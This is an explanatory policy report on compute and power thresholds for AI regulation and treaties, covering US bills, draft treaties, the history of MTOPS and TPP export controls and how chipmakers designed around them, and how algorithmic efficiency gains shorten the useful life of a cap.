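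The test also covers facilities that have nothing to do with AI. Some bitcoin mines meet both conditions because they draw far more than 20 megawatts and submerge their machines in liquid, but their chips can't train a model. El Capitan, a supercomputer the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and is liquid-cooled. Unlike the mines, it has chips that could train AI, equivalent to roughly 40,000 H100s.

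The bill covers upgrades, so operators could not easily avoid it by putting better chips into halls that already have power, as they could under a ban on connecting new sites. Its definition of a data center includes server racks, so replacing a rack probably counts as an upgrade, but a court might have to decide whether replacing only the chips inside one also counts.

The Energy Department could enforce the moratorium with subpoenas and inspections, and it would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center. The reports would have to include energy and water use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not the number or type of chips. This omission is reasonable because the bill mainly addresses the effect of data centers on workers and communities, but it means readers could only guess a data center's computing capacity from its power draw.

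The Senate bill would apply the same definition abroad by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws, which at present means nearly everywhere. The threshold Sanders set for construction in the United States would therefore also determine which foreign buyers can get American chips.

New York legislators have also proposed a moratorium that would apply to sites of 20 megawatts or more. If that threshold becomes standard, developers will have a strong reason to plan sites of 19 megawatts.

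The EU's reporting threshold is much lower. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report each year on their electricity and water use, among other things. The European Commission publishes only totals. The system does not identify AI facilities, but it shows that thousands of owners can report their power to an international body without much trouble. Data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection are exempt, and the defense exemption would be a serious weakness in a treaty.

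The European threshold covers only the power for computing equipment, whereas the American one covers power for the whole site. After cooling and other overhead, a 20-megawatt site has about 14 to 17 megawatts for its computers. A third possible measure is the capacity of the grid connection, which is often much larger than the site's actual use. Any treaty that set a threshold in megawatts would have to specify which measure applies.

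### The superintelligence ban has no known capacity limit

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The law would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. The summary contains no figure for training computation, chips or power.

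Press accounts of the bill don't mention a capacity limit either. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six "precursor" traits and bans any system with at least one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. The agency might be able to add a capacity limit later, because companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system.

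A ban on capabilities has an advantage over a hardware limit because it also applies to dangerous models trained on small clusters. But a company can't be sure what a model can do until the model is trained, and by then the company may already have broken the law. The penalties go up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Reason also argues that today's models already have some of the banned traits, since the sponsors said these models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

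Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities too. They chose training computation because nobody can confidently predict the abilities of an untrained model. A numerical limit also avoids disputes over words such as "advanced", which is why arms control treaties often contain one. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

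### Capacity limits in proposed treaties

If governments know how much training computation they want to prevent, they can work out a capacity limit from the time they would need to notice and respond:

capacity limit = training limit ÷ (share of peak speed achieved × shortest acceptable training time)

Suppose regulators want any training run of 10^26 operations to take at least a year, and training achieves 40 percent of peak speed. They would then need to limit a cluster's peak capacity to about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 8,000 H100-equivalents. Lowering the training limit to 10^24 operations would reduce the cluster limit to 80 H100-equivalents.

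Three proposals combine limits on training with limits on capacity. The row for the executive order is for comparison:

| Proposal | Training computation | Computing capacity | Power for that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (reporting only) | 10^26 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | about 100 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s for running AI | about 100 MW |
| Miotti et al. | several tiers | several tiers, to slow down any illegal training | depends on the tier |
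| Scher et al. | 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring from 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | about 20 kW |

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes his proposal in the essay *Keep the Future Human*, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues make theirs in *A Narrow Path*. Aguirre's capacity figure is more than 6,000 times the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. Much of the gap comes from their different purposes. Aguirre wants to cap the largest AI systems, while Scher and colleagues want to know about every cluster that could do a meaningful amount of training. Under their draft, an owner may have far more than 16 H100-equivalents, but only in a declared facility that admits inspectors.

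The limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters is based on how long prohibited training would take. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. An undeclared cluster could therefore do some training that ought to be monitored, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

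The other reason for the number is that it affects very few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think the limit might have to fall to eight, a single standard server, and they admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to detect.

The draft also sets a memory limit. A cluster needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, the same as 16 H100s, even if its computing capacity is below the limit for that. Five of Nvidia's B300 chips exceed the memory limit, so the rule is stricter for new chips than the phrase "16 H100-equivalents" suggests. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to spread illegal training over many small clusters, since each could hold only part of a large model.

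### From megawatts to training computation

Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 10 megawatts can run about 7,000 of them. Newer chips do more with the same power. Colossus 2 needs roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling, so 10 megawatts there could run 10,000 H100-equivalents, with a combined peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s.

If the owner trains one model on them for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, the total is:

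10^19 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is well above the 2 × 10^25 operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and 35 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. A 20-megawatt site, just small enough not to meet the power test in the Sanders moratorium, could perform as many operations in a month as GPT-4's training took.

If computing per megawatt keeps rising by about 40 percent a year, as it has at the largest sites, and the owner keeps replacing old chips, a limit of 10 megawatts becomes steadily looser:

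| End of year | H100-equivalents at 10 MW | FLOP in 100 days | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 289 |
| 2027 | 14,000 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 207 |
| 2029 | 27,000 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 105 |
| 2031 | 54,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 54 |

At 30 percent a year, the low end of the International Energy Agency's range for chips, the site would still have 37,000 H100-equivalents in 2031. At 40 percent a year, negotiators would have to reduce a 10-megawatt limit to about 1.9 megawatts over those five years to keep capacity at 10^19 FLOP/s. They could write that reduction of 29 percent a year into the treaty, but its strictness would then depend on a forecast of chip design. If progress slowed, the limit would force owners to switch off chips that had been legal the year before.

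A limit in FLOP/s tightens rather than loosens as chips become more efficient, because the same capacity fits into fewer and cheaper machines. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents affects few private owners today, but it would eventually apply to equipment that ordinary businesses buy, as happened with earlier limits on computer performance. The law firm Cravath (2026) warns that thresholds for training computation may not last either, because new model designs make training more efficient.

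### The same megawatts with different chips

Power is an even poorer guide to computing when countries use different chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 processors:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 16 bits | 300 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 180 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| In H100-equivalents | about 300 | about 180 |
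| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.8 kW | 0.8 kW |

Huawei's system has more computing capacity than Nvidia's but needs 2.3 times as much power per unit of capacity. An inspector who knew only that a hall supplied 10 megawatts to its computers might find 5,400 H100-equivalents of Huawei hardware there or 12,500 of Nvidia hardware.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost exactly the threshold in the 2023 executive order. If Horinger used only CloudMatrix systems, its computers would need about 180 megawatts, while Colossus 2 uses about 85 for the same capacity.

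An equal limit in megawatts would therefore give American companies more than twice as much computing as Chinese ones, and China seems unlikely to agree to that. It could ask for a larger power allowance to make up the difference, but this would become too generous as soon as Huawei's chips improved or Chinese companies obtained better ones. A limit in FLOP/s avoids this dispute but requires inspectors to see the chips, which both governments would find harder to accept than outside measurements of power.

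Power still works as a trigger for inspections. An error of a factor of two or three hardly matters if it only leads to inspectors visiting the site and counting the chips. For example, a treaty could require owners to declare every data center above one megawatt and apply the actual limit to each one's computing capacity.

### Where one facility ends

Every threshold for a facility gives the owner a reason to split the facility. The executive order was especially easy to avoid because it required reporting only for clusters that met all of its conditions. A company with 120,000 H100s could have put half of them in a second data center and had no cluster to report, even if fast cables joined the two sites.

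Sanders's bill treats contiguous, adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites as one. A campus divided by a road would count as one site, but it is unclear whether sites in two cities linked by a fiber cable would. "Otherwise connected" could mean only that the land touches.

Scher and colleagues' draft counts chips as part of the same cluster if they are in one place, if more than 25 gigabits per second can pass between their servers, or if they work together over any network. The bandwidth figure is above what internet connections outside data centers usually provide, so it shouldn't affect people at home. The last condition covers companies that learn to train over slower links, but an inspector can't apply it by looking at the hardware and would need records of traffic or software to prove that distant chips are working on the same model.

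The draft also forbids owners to split up a cluster or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring, so a violation depends on intent. A university with ten H100s in each of two departments has probably not split up a cluster, but a company that moves into two offices a week after the treaty takes effect probably has. Purchase records from before the negotiations could help inspectors distinguish such cases.

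Several companies may share a large campus, as Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI do at Abilene. Sanders's bill adds up everything that one company and any companies under common control own or operate on a site. If three unrelated companies each built 15 megawatts side by side, none would reach the 20-megawatt threshold, even if all three rented their chips to the same AI developer. A landlord with thirty small tenants could reach it even if no tenant had a large cluster. A rule about training would make more sense if it added up the chips that one customer can use for a single job, but that information is in rental contracts, which companies usually keep secret.

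Data centers often house AI chips alongside ordinary servers, so a regulator who inferred a site's AI capacity from its power draw could easily overestimate it, as Epoch AI did with Meta's Prometheus. Scher and colleagues ask governments to avoid mixing the two kinds of hardware, much as the 1991 START treaty banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites to make inspections easier. They don't insist on it, because mixed data centers are common and separating the hardware might cost more than monitoring it.

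They also see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft counts any hardware that someone could configure for AI toward the limit. El Capitan would therefore need monitoring, which the United States would surely resist because the supercomputer simulates nuclear weapons. The draft allows automated checks and less physical access at such sensitive sites. Inspectors could also restrict the precision of the calculations, since many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers and AI does not.

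### Training and everyday use

The same cluster can train a new model one week and run existing ones for customers the next. A limit on capacity or power therefore restricts the services that people already rely on as well as the development of new models. That suits Sanders's moratorium, which covers the "development or operation" of AI, but not a treaty like Scher and colleagues', which is meant to let existing models keep running.

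Inspectors would separate training from answering questions by restricting how chips communicate. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results to update one model. A model that only answers questions can run as many separate copies, each on a small group of chips. If inspectors limit the bandwidth between groups, the copies can keep working, but a large training run becomes very slow. Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match.

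Newer training methods blur this distinction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. The attempts can take up most of the computation. They look just like everyday use, and separate groups of chips can do them without much communication. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but inspectors would have to find out whether anyone later used the results to update a model, which they can't determine from the chips' capacity and power draw.

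## How earlier limits on computer performance aged

The United States put performance limits into its export rules for fast computers in the 1990s and for AI chips in 2022. It has had to revise both many times, which gives some idea of how long performance limits in a treaty would last before they needed revision.

### MTOPS limits from 1992 to 2006

In the 1990s, the US government wanted to keep fast computers away from weapons designers abroad, so it required a license to export any computer rated above a set number of millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the successive limits. The figures below from 1995 onward are for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

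| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | about 2 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1–2 years |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 46 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 49 months |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Two limits lasted around four years because officials waited longer to revise them, not because those limits were better chosen. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the combined ratings of about twenty of them equaled the limit then in force.

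Officials set the limits by asking manufacturers what they were about to sell. In August 2000, the industry expected computers with eight processors and 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so the government set the limit at 28,000. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, objected that the law also required the President to consider military uses. An earlier study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the President's report mentioned 22 of them.

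Clusters were a more basic problem, because the limit applied to single machines and anyone could buy ordinary computers without a license and link them. By 1999 engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of August 2000. An Indian facility that the US government suspected of links to weapons programs was advertising its own clustered system. Buyers could also order a machine with only one of its four processor slots filled and add the other three processors later.

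Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff without a manufacturer's software had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. GAO still concluded that the controls were ineffective. Raising the limit to 70,000 MTOPS would not have solved the problem, because MTOPS did not measure how fast a computer could fetch data from memory or how well its processors were connected. A computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

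Changing the numbers was also slow. Exporters had to notify the government of sales above a separate, lower limit, and any increase in that limit took effect six months after the President reported it to Congress. The increase he reported in July 1999 took effect in February 2000, just as he announced the next one. That one took effect on August 14, sixteen days before he announced a third.

Inspections lagged behind too. In January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 visits to check on exported computers, some of which had since become too slow to need a license.

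### The change to adjusted peak performance

In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the new metric into American rules the following April. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.) The metric adds up the speed of all the processors in a computer:

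adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × peak speed on 64-bit numbers)

Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, have a weight of 0.9, and all other processors have a weight of 0.3. The bureau wanted the controls to apply to specially built supercomputers rather than clusters of ordinary machines. It set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, which allowed 2.5 trillion operations per second on ordinary processors but only 0.83 trillion on vector processors.

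This did not prevent clustering. The bureau acknowledged that Chinese clusters were already among the world's 500 fastest computers and chose the limit with them in mind. In *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO reported that it could not establish why officials had picked 0.75 over other values, and that 28 of the 29 computers the government had licensed under strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license.

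The metric stayed in use much longer than the numerical limit. The Wassenaar states agreed to raise the limit in 2009, 2011 and 2013, and the Department of Commerce's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) contains further changes. In February 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security was still revising a license exception that uses the metric.

But the metric is useless for AI because it leaves out operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, which AI now mostly relies on. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded these operations in 2006 because cheap multimedia processors could do them and they were a poor indicator of performance on scientific work. Nvidia's H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it a rating of about 10 at the metric's lower weight. The newer B300 is much faster at AI, but Nvidia cut its 64-bit speed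 to about 1.3 trillion operations per second, so its rating is about 0.4, below the 2006 limit.

### AI chip controls since 2022

The chip controls of October 2022 introduced a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by bit length, which the bureau now calls total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824. A chip needed a license for China if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips.

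Nvidia could avoid the rule by missing just one of the two conditions. Its A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same TPP but a link speed of 400. It later made a Chinese version of the H100, the H800, which also had a slower link but kept the full 16-bit speed.

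The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule a year later, dropping the condition on link speed but keeping the TPP threshold of 4,800. It also covered slower chips with a high TPP for their area, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit by combining many small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed a license. But the H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, more than the H100, so it was well suited to running trained models. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to license its export.

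| Rule | Metric | Time until the next major change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP and link speed | 13 months |
| November 2023 | TPP, and TPP for the chip's area | 17 months, until the H20 restriction |
| January 2025 | total TPP per country | 4 months, never enforced |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth | in force for 11 months |
| November 2026 | total TPP that a data center provides to Chinese and certain other companies | in force since November 19 |

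The third rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It exempted 18 close allies and gave most other countries a quota of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, days before most of the rule would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The quotas would have shrunk relative to the largest clusters. Fifty thousand H100s equaled half of xAI's first Memphis cluster when it started up in September 2024, but about a thirtieth of Colossus 2 by November 2026.

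In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the controls. The bureau now considers individual applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900. The bureau seems to have set the TPP limit just above an existing product, as officials did in 2000. But the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit the limits.

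Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated cloud computing as outside its export rules since 2009. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this in November and formally repealed the country quotas. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

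Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold also applies to the total across linked data centers. The threshold therefore covers clusters directly, which the MTOPS limits never did. However, the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and inspectors may find it hard to check that a customer uses its chips only for that purpose.

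### The number, the metric or the procedure?

The numerical limits went out of date most often, but officials could correct them. Problems with the metric did more damage because changing the limit didn't solve them. No MTOPS limit on single machines could have stopped people from clustering them. Under the 2022 chip rule, the bureau could have lowered the limit on link speed, but Nvidia could have cut the speed again. Each new metric also showed chip designers which features they could still improve. Nvidia first reduced link speed, then computing speed, but gave the H20 fast memory.

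The Dutch restrictions on exporting EUV machines to China have not needed a new definition since 2019 because they name a type of equipment. Nvidia can set a chip's link speed almost anywhere, so it can sell a product just below a limit. ASML has no similar option with EUV, since its next best machines use light with a wavelength 14 times as long. When governments restricted those older machines too, they had to write performance figures into the rules. The EUV restriction has not fully achieved its aim, since SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips without EUV.

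The lack of a good updating procedure made the other problems worse. Congress's six-month wait was about as long as a typical limit lasted in 2000, and officials sometimes failed to update every mention of a number. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on license processing.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is more encouraging for a treaty, because dozens of states, including Russia, updated a shared limit on computer performance several times. But they mostly loosened it, which benefited their own manufacturers. An AI treaty might have to tighten its limits, which would cost some of its members money. The arrangement also works by consensus, so one member can block a change, as Russia has often done since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

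### Limits that update themselves

A formula can also update a limit as technology improves, without new negotiation. GAO described several such ideas in 2000. Under one from Sandia National Laboratories, the Commerce Department would check every six months which processors had entered mass production, then set the limit at a multiple of one processor's performance. With a multiple of eight, a 3,500-MTOPS processor would have produced a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, the same as the actual limit for August 2000. The 6,100-MTOPS processor due that fall would have raised it to 48,800 MTOPS.

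Another idea was to require a license for any computer fast enough for the Top 500, a public list of the world's fastest computers published twice a year. The government could also have set the limit at the 100th or 250th place. One or two new processors would not suddenly change such a limit. But owners report their own results, as GAO noted in 2006, and can keep a computer off the list by not reporting it.

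A third proposal was to count processors and ignore their speed. A limit of eight processors would not need revision as chips improved, but the industry could not agree on what counts as one processor.

Recent American rules contain relative limits too. The January 2026 rule caps a chip's sales to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so the cap stops growing once Americans move on to newer chips. The 2025 quota rule restricted exports of the trained parameters of powerful closed models, but exempted any model weaker than the best one anyone could download. As downloadable models improved, the restriction would have applied only to ever stronger closed models.

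A treaty could apply the same idea to clusters by setting its limit at 1 percent of the largest known cluster. That is now Colossus 2, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the limit would be 15,000. If the size of the largest cluster keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the limit would reach about 50,000 in a year and 160,000 in two. That would work well for a register, because inspectors would not have to deal with a growing number of small clusters as computing became cheaper.

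A limit tied to the size of the largest cluster would be a poor basis for a ban. Developers could legally build clusters in 2028 eleven times as large as those the treaty had banned in 2026, and the company with the largest cluster could raise everyone's limit by expanding it. How dangerous a computer is doesn't depend on how fast the best one is. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers designed the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter plane, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, about a seventh as powerful as the computers that, from 1996, civilian buyers in China could get without a license.

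A relative limit suits a country that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, which was largely the purpose of the American controls. A treaty ban meant to prevent a particular danger needs a fixed limit that changes only when the treaty's members revise their estimate of how much computing that danger requires.

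## Algorithmic efficiency and the useful life of a threshold

Lawmakers set a fixed limit on computing to keep developers from reaching a dangerous capability. But developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so the same capability takes less computing every year. An amount of computing that is under the limit and produces a harmless model today could produce a dangerous one in a few years. How soon this happens depends mainly on how fast training becomes more efficient, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

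### Measuring efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation it takes to train a model to a given capability. It includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. If an old training recipe needs 10^25 operations to reach a certain test score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^24, efficiency has risen fourfold. A training run's effective compute is the computation it uses multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. With the new recipe, a run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25, because a developer using the old recipe would need that many operations to match it.

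The most direct way to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of capability and compare the least computation needed to train a model to that level in successive years. In a 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same computation to train, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference implies a gain of two to five times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-2 as the fixed level. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match it 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

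This method can give badly wrong estimates when it uses few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year.

Statistical models use more of the data but need more assumptions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 AI models on a common scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

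capability = *k* × ln(training computation) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of more computation and *b* the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from Meta's Llama models, because models within one Llama family differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

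That result depends heavily on *k*. One Llama generation gives a gain of four and another gives 20, and statistical error widens the range to between one (no gain) and 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got about nine. They also left out models trained on the output of larger ones.

A third approach is to replace a modern model's components one at a time with older equivalents and measure how much more computation the model then needs to predict text equally well. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type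 of network that Transformers replaced, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Such experiments identify the causes of efficiency gains, which the other methods can't do, but they are affordable only with small models.

### Gains that grow with scale

A 2024 statistical study by Ho, Besiroglu and others found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models, even after adding generous estimates for data and other changes they hadn't tested.

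They found much of the rest by training LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a 29th to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the gain is 352-fold.

The other large gain came from a better division of computation between model size and training text. An influential formula from 2020 favored size too much, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022. The mistake mattered little in small runs and more in large ones, and fixing it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. All the other changes together add a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

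On this account, much of the apparent stream of inventions came from developers using two old ideas in ever larger training runs. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer that keeps using the same modern algorithms and only buys more chips. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

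The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested had 29 million parameters, and their results have to hold for runs at least ten thousand times larger than any they tried. They also didn't test changes in data, which others consider the main source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model recipes from different years with public datasets from different years. In runs of 10^19 operations, the 2025 data were 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data, and the 2025 model recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that better data help large models less, because large models have room to absorb some low-quality data.

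| Source | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024), in Epoch AI | statistical model, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | statistical model across many benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Aaron Scher (2025), in Epoch AI | falling computation at fixed capability | 20 | 2–200 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | falling training time for GPT-2's level | 2.5 | – |
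| Gundlach and colleagues | removing innovations, then extrapolating | 2.1 | – |
| Patel and Han | old and new recipes and data at small scale | 1.9 | – |
| Epoch AI | judgment based on the literature, all training | 10 | 2–50 |

Epoch AI's best guess is higher than most of the measurements because it includes training after the initial phase, for which there is little public data. The guess is hard to believe over long periods. A tenfold gain each year would make the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design.

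Other evidence suggests much slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of public models, found that the best performance developers could reliably reach with a given amount of computation stayed stable over time for most tasks, with mathematical reasoning the main exception. This finding is hard to reconcile with the comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, but it is a reason to take the low end of the range seriously.

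### OpenAI's loss data

Until November 2026, outsiders had to estimate progress at the leading companies from benchmarks and guesses about computation. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Base models have been through pretraining only, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

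*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzes the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

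The drop in loss can't be converted into an efficiency gain because OpenAI plotted loss against time rather than training computation, as Raschka notes with regret. Larger training runs may explain part of the drop. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that they explain much of it. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects catching up, and that pace may not last.

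Others doubt the measurements themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens, and the company admits that its test sample is small. But even if the break is real and temporary, it is awkward for a treaty, because negotiators who relied on the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have chosen a limit just before pretraining progress sped up.

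### How long a cap lasts

The useful life of a cap follows from three numbers. *M* is the safety margin: how many times more effective compute the dangerous capability requires than the largest legal training run has on the day the cap takes effect. Every year, better hardware multiplies what a legal facility can perform by *h*, and better algorithms and data multiply the value of each operation by *s*. After *T* years, the largest legal run has (*h* × *s*)^*T* times its original effective compute. The cap stops working when that equals the margin:

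(*h* × *s*)^*T* = *M*, so *T* = ln *M* / (ln *h* + ln *s*)

For a cap on power, *h* is about 1.4, the factor by which computing per megawatt grows each year at the largest sites. For a cap on operations or on operations per second, *h* is 1, because better chips don't change what the cap allows.

| Yearly gain *s* | Power cap, *M* = 10 | Power cap, *M* = 100 | Power cap, *M* = 1,000 | Cap on FLOP or FLOP/s, *M* = 100 |
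|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 years | 4.5 years | 6.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 50 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |

A new leading-edge fab takes three to five years to build and bring to full output. If *s* is 3, a power cap with a hundredfold margin expires at about the earliest date a fab begun the same day could reach full output. If *s* is 10, the cap expires before most new fabs would make their first wafers. The fab is still at or close to the leading edge when it opens, but a megawatt limit written when construction began no longer has its intended effect.

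The margin also shrinks while a rule is being negotiated. With an *s* of 3, a hundredfold margin on a power cap would run out in less than the 40 months that passed between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force.

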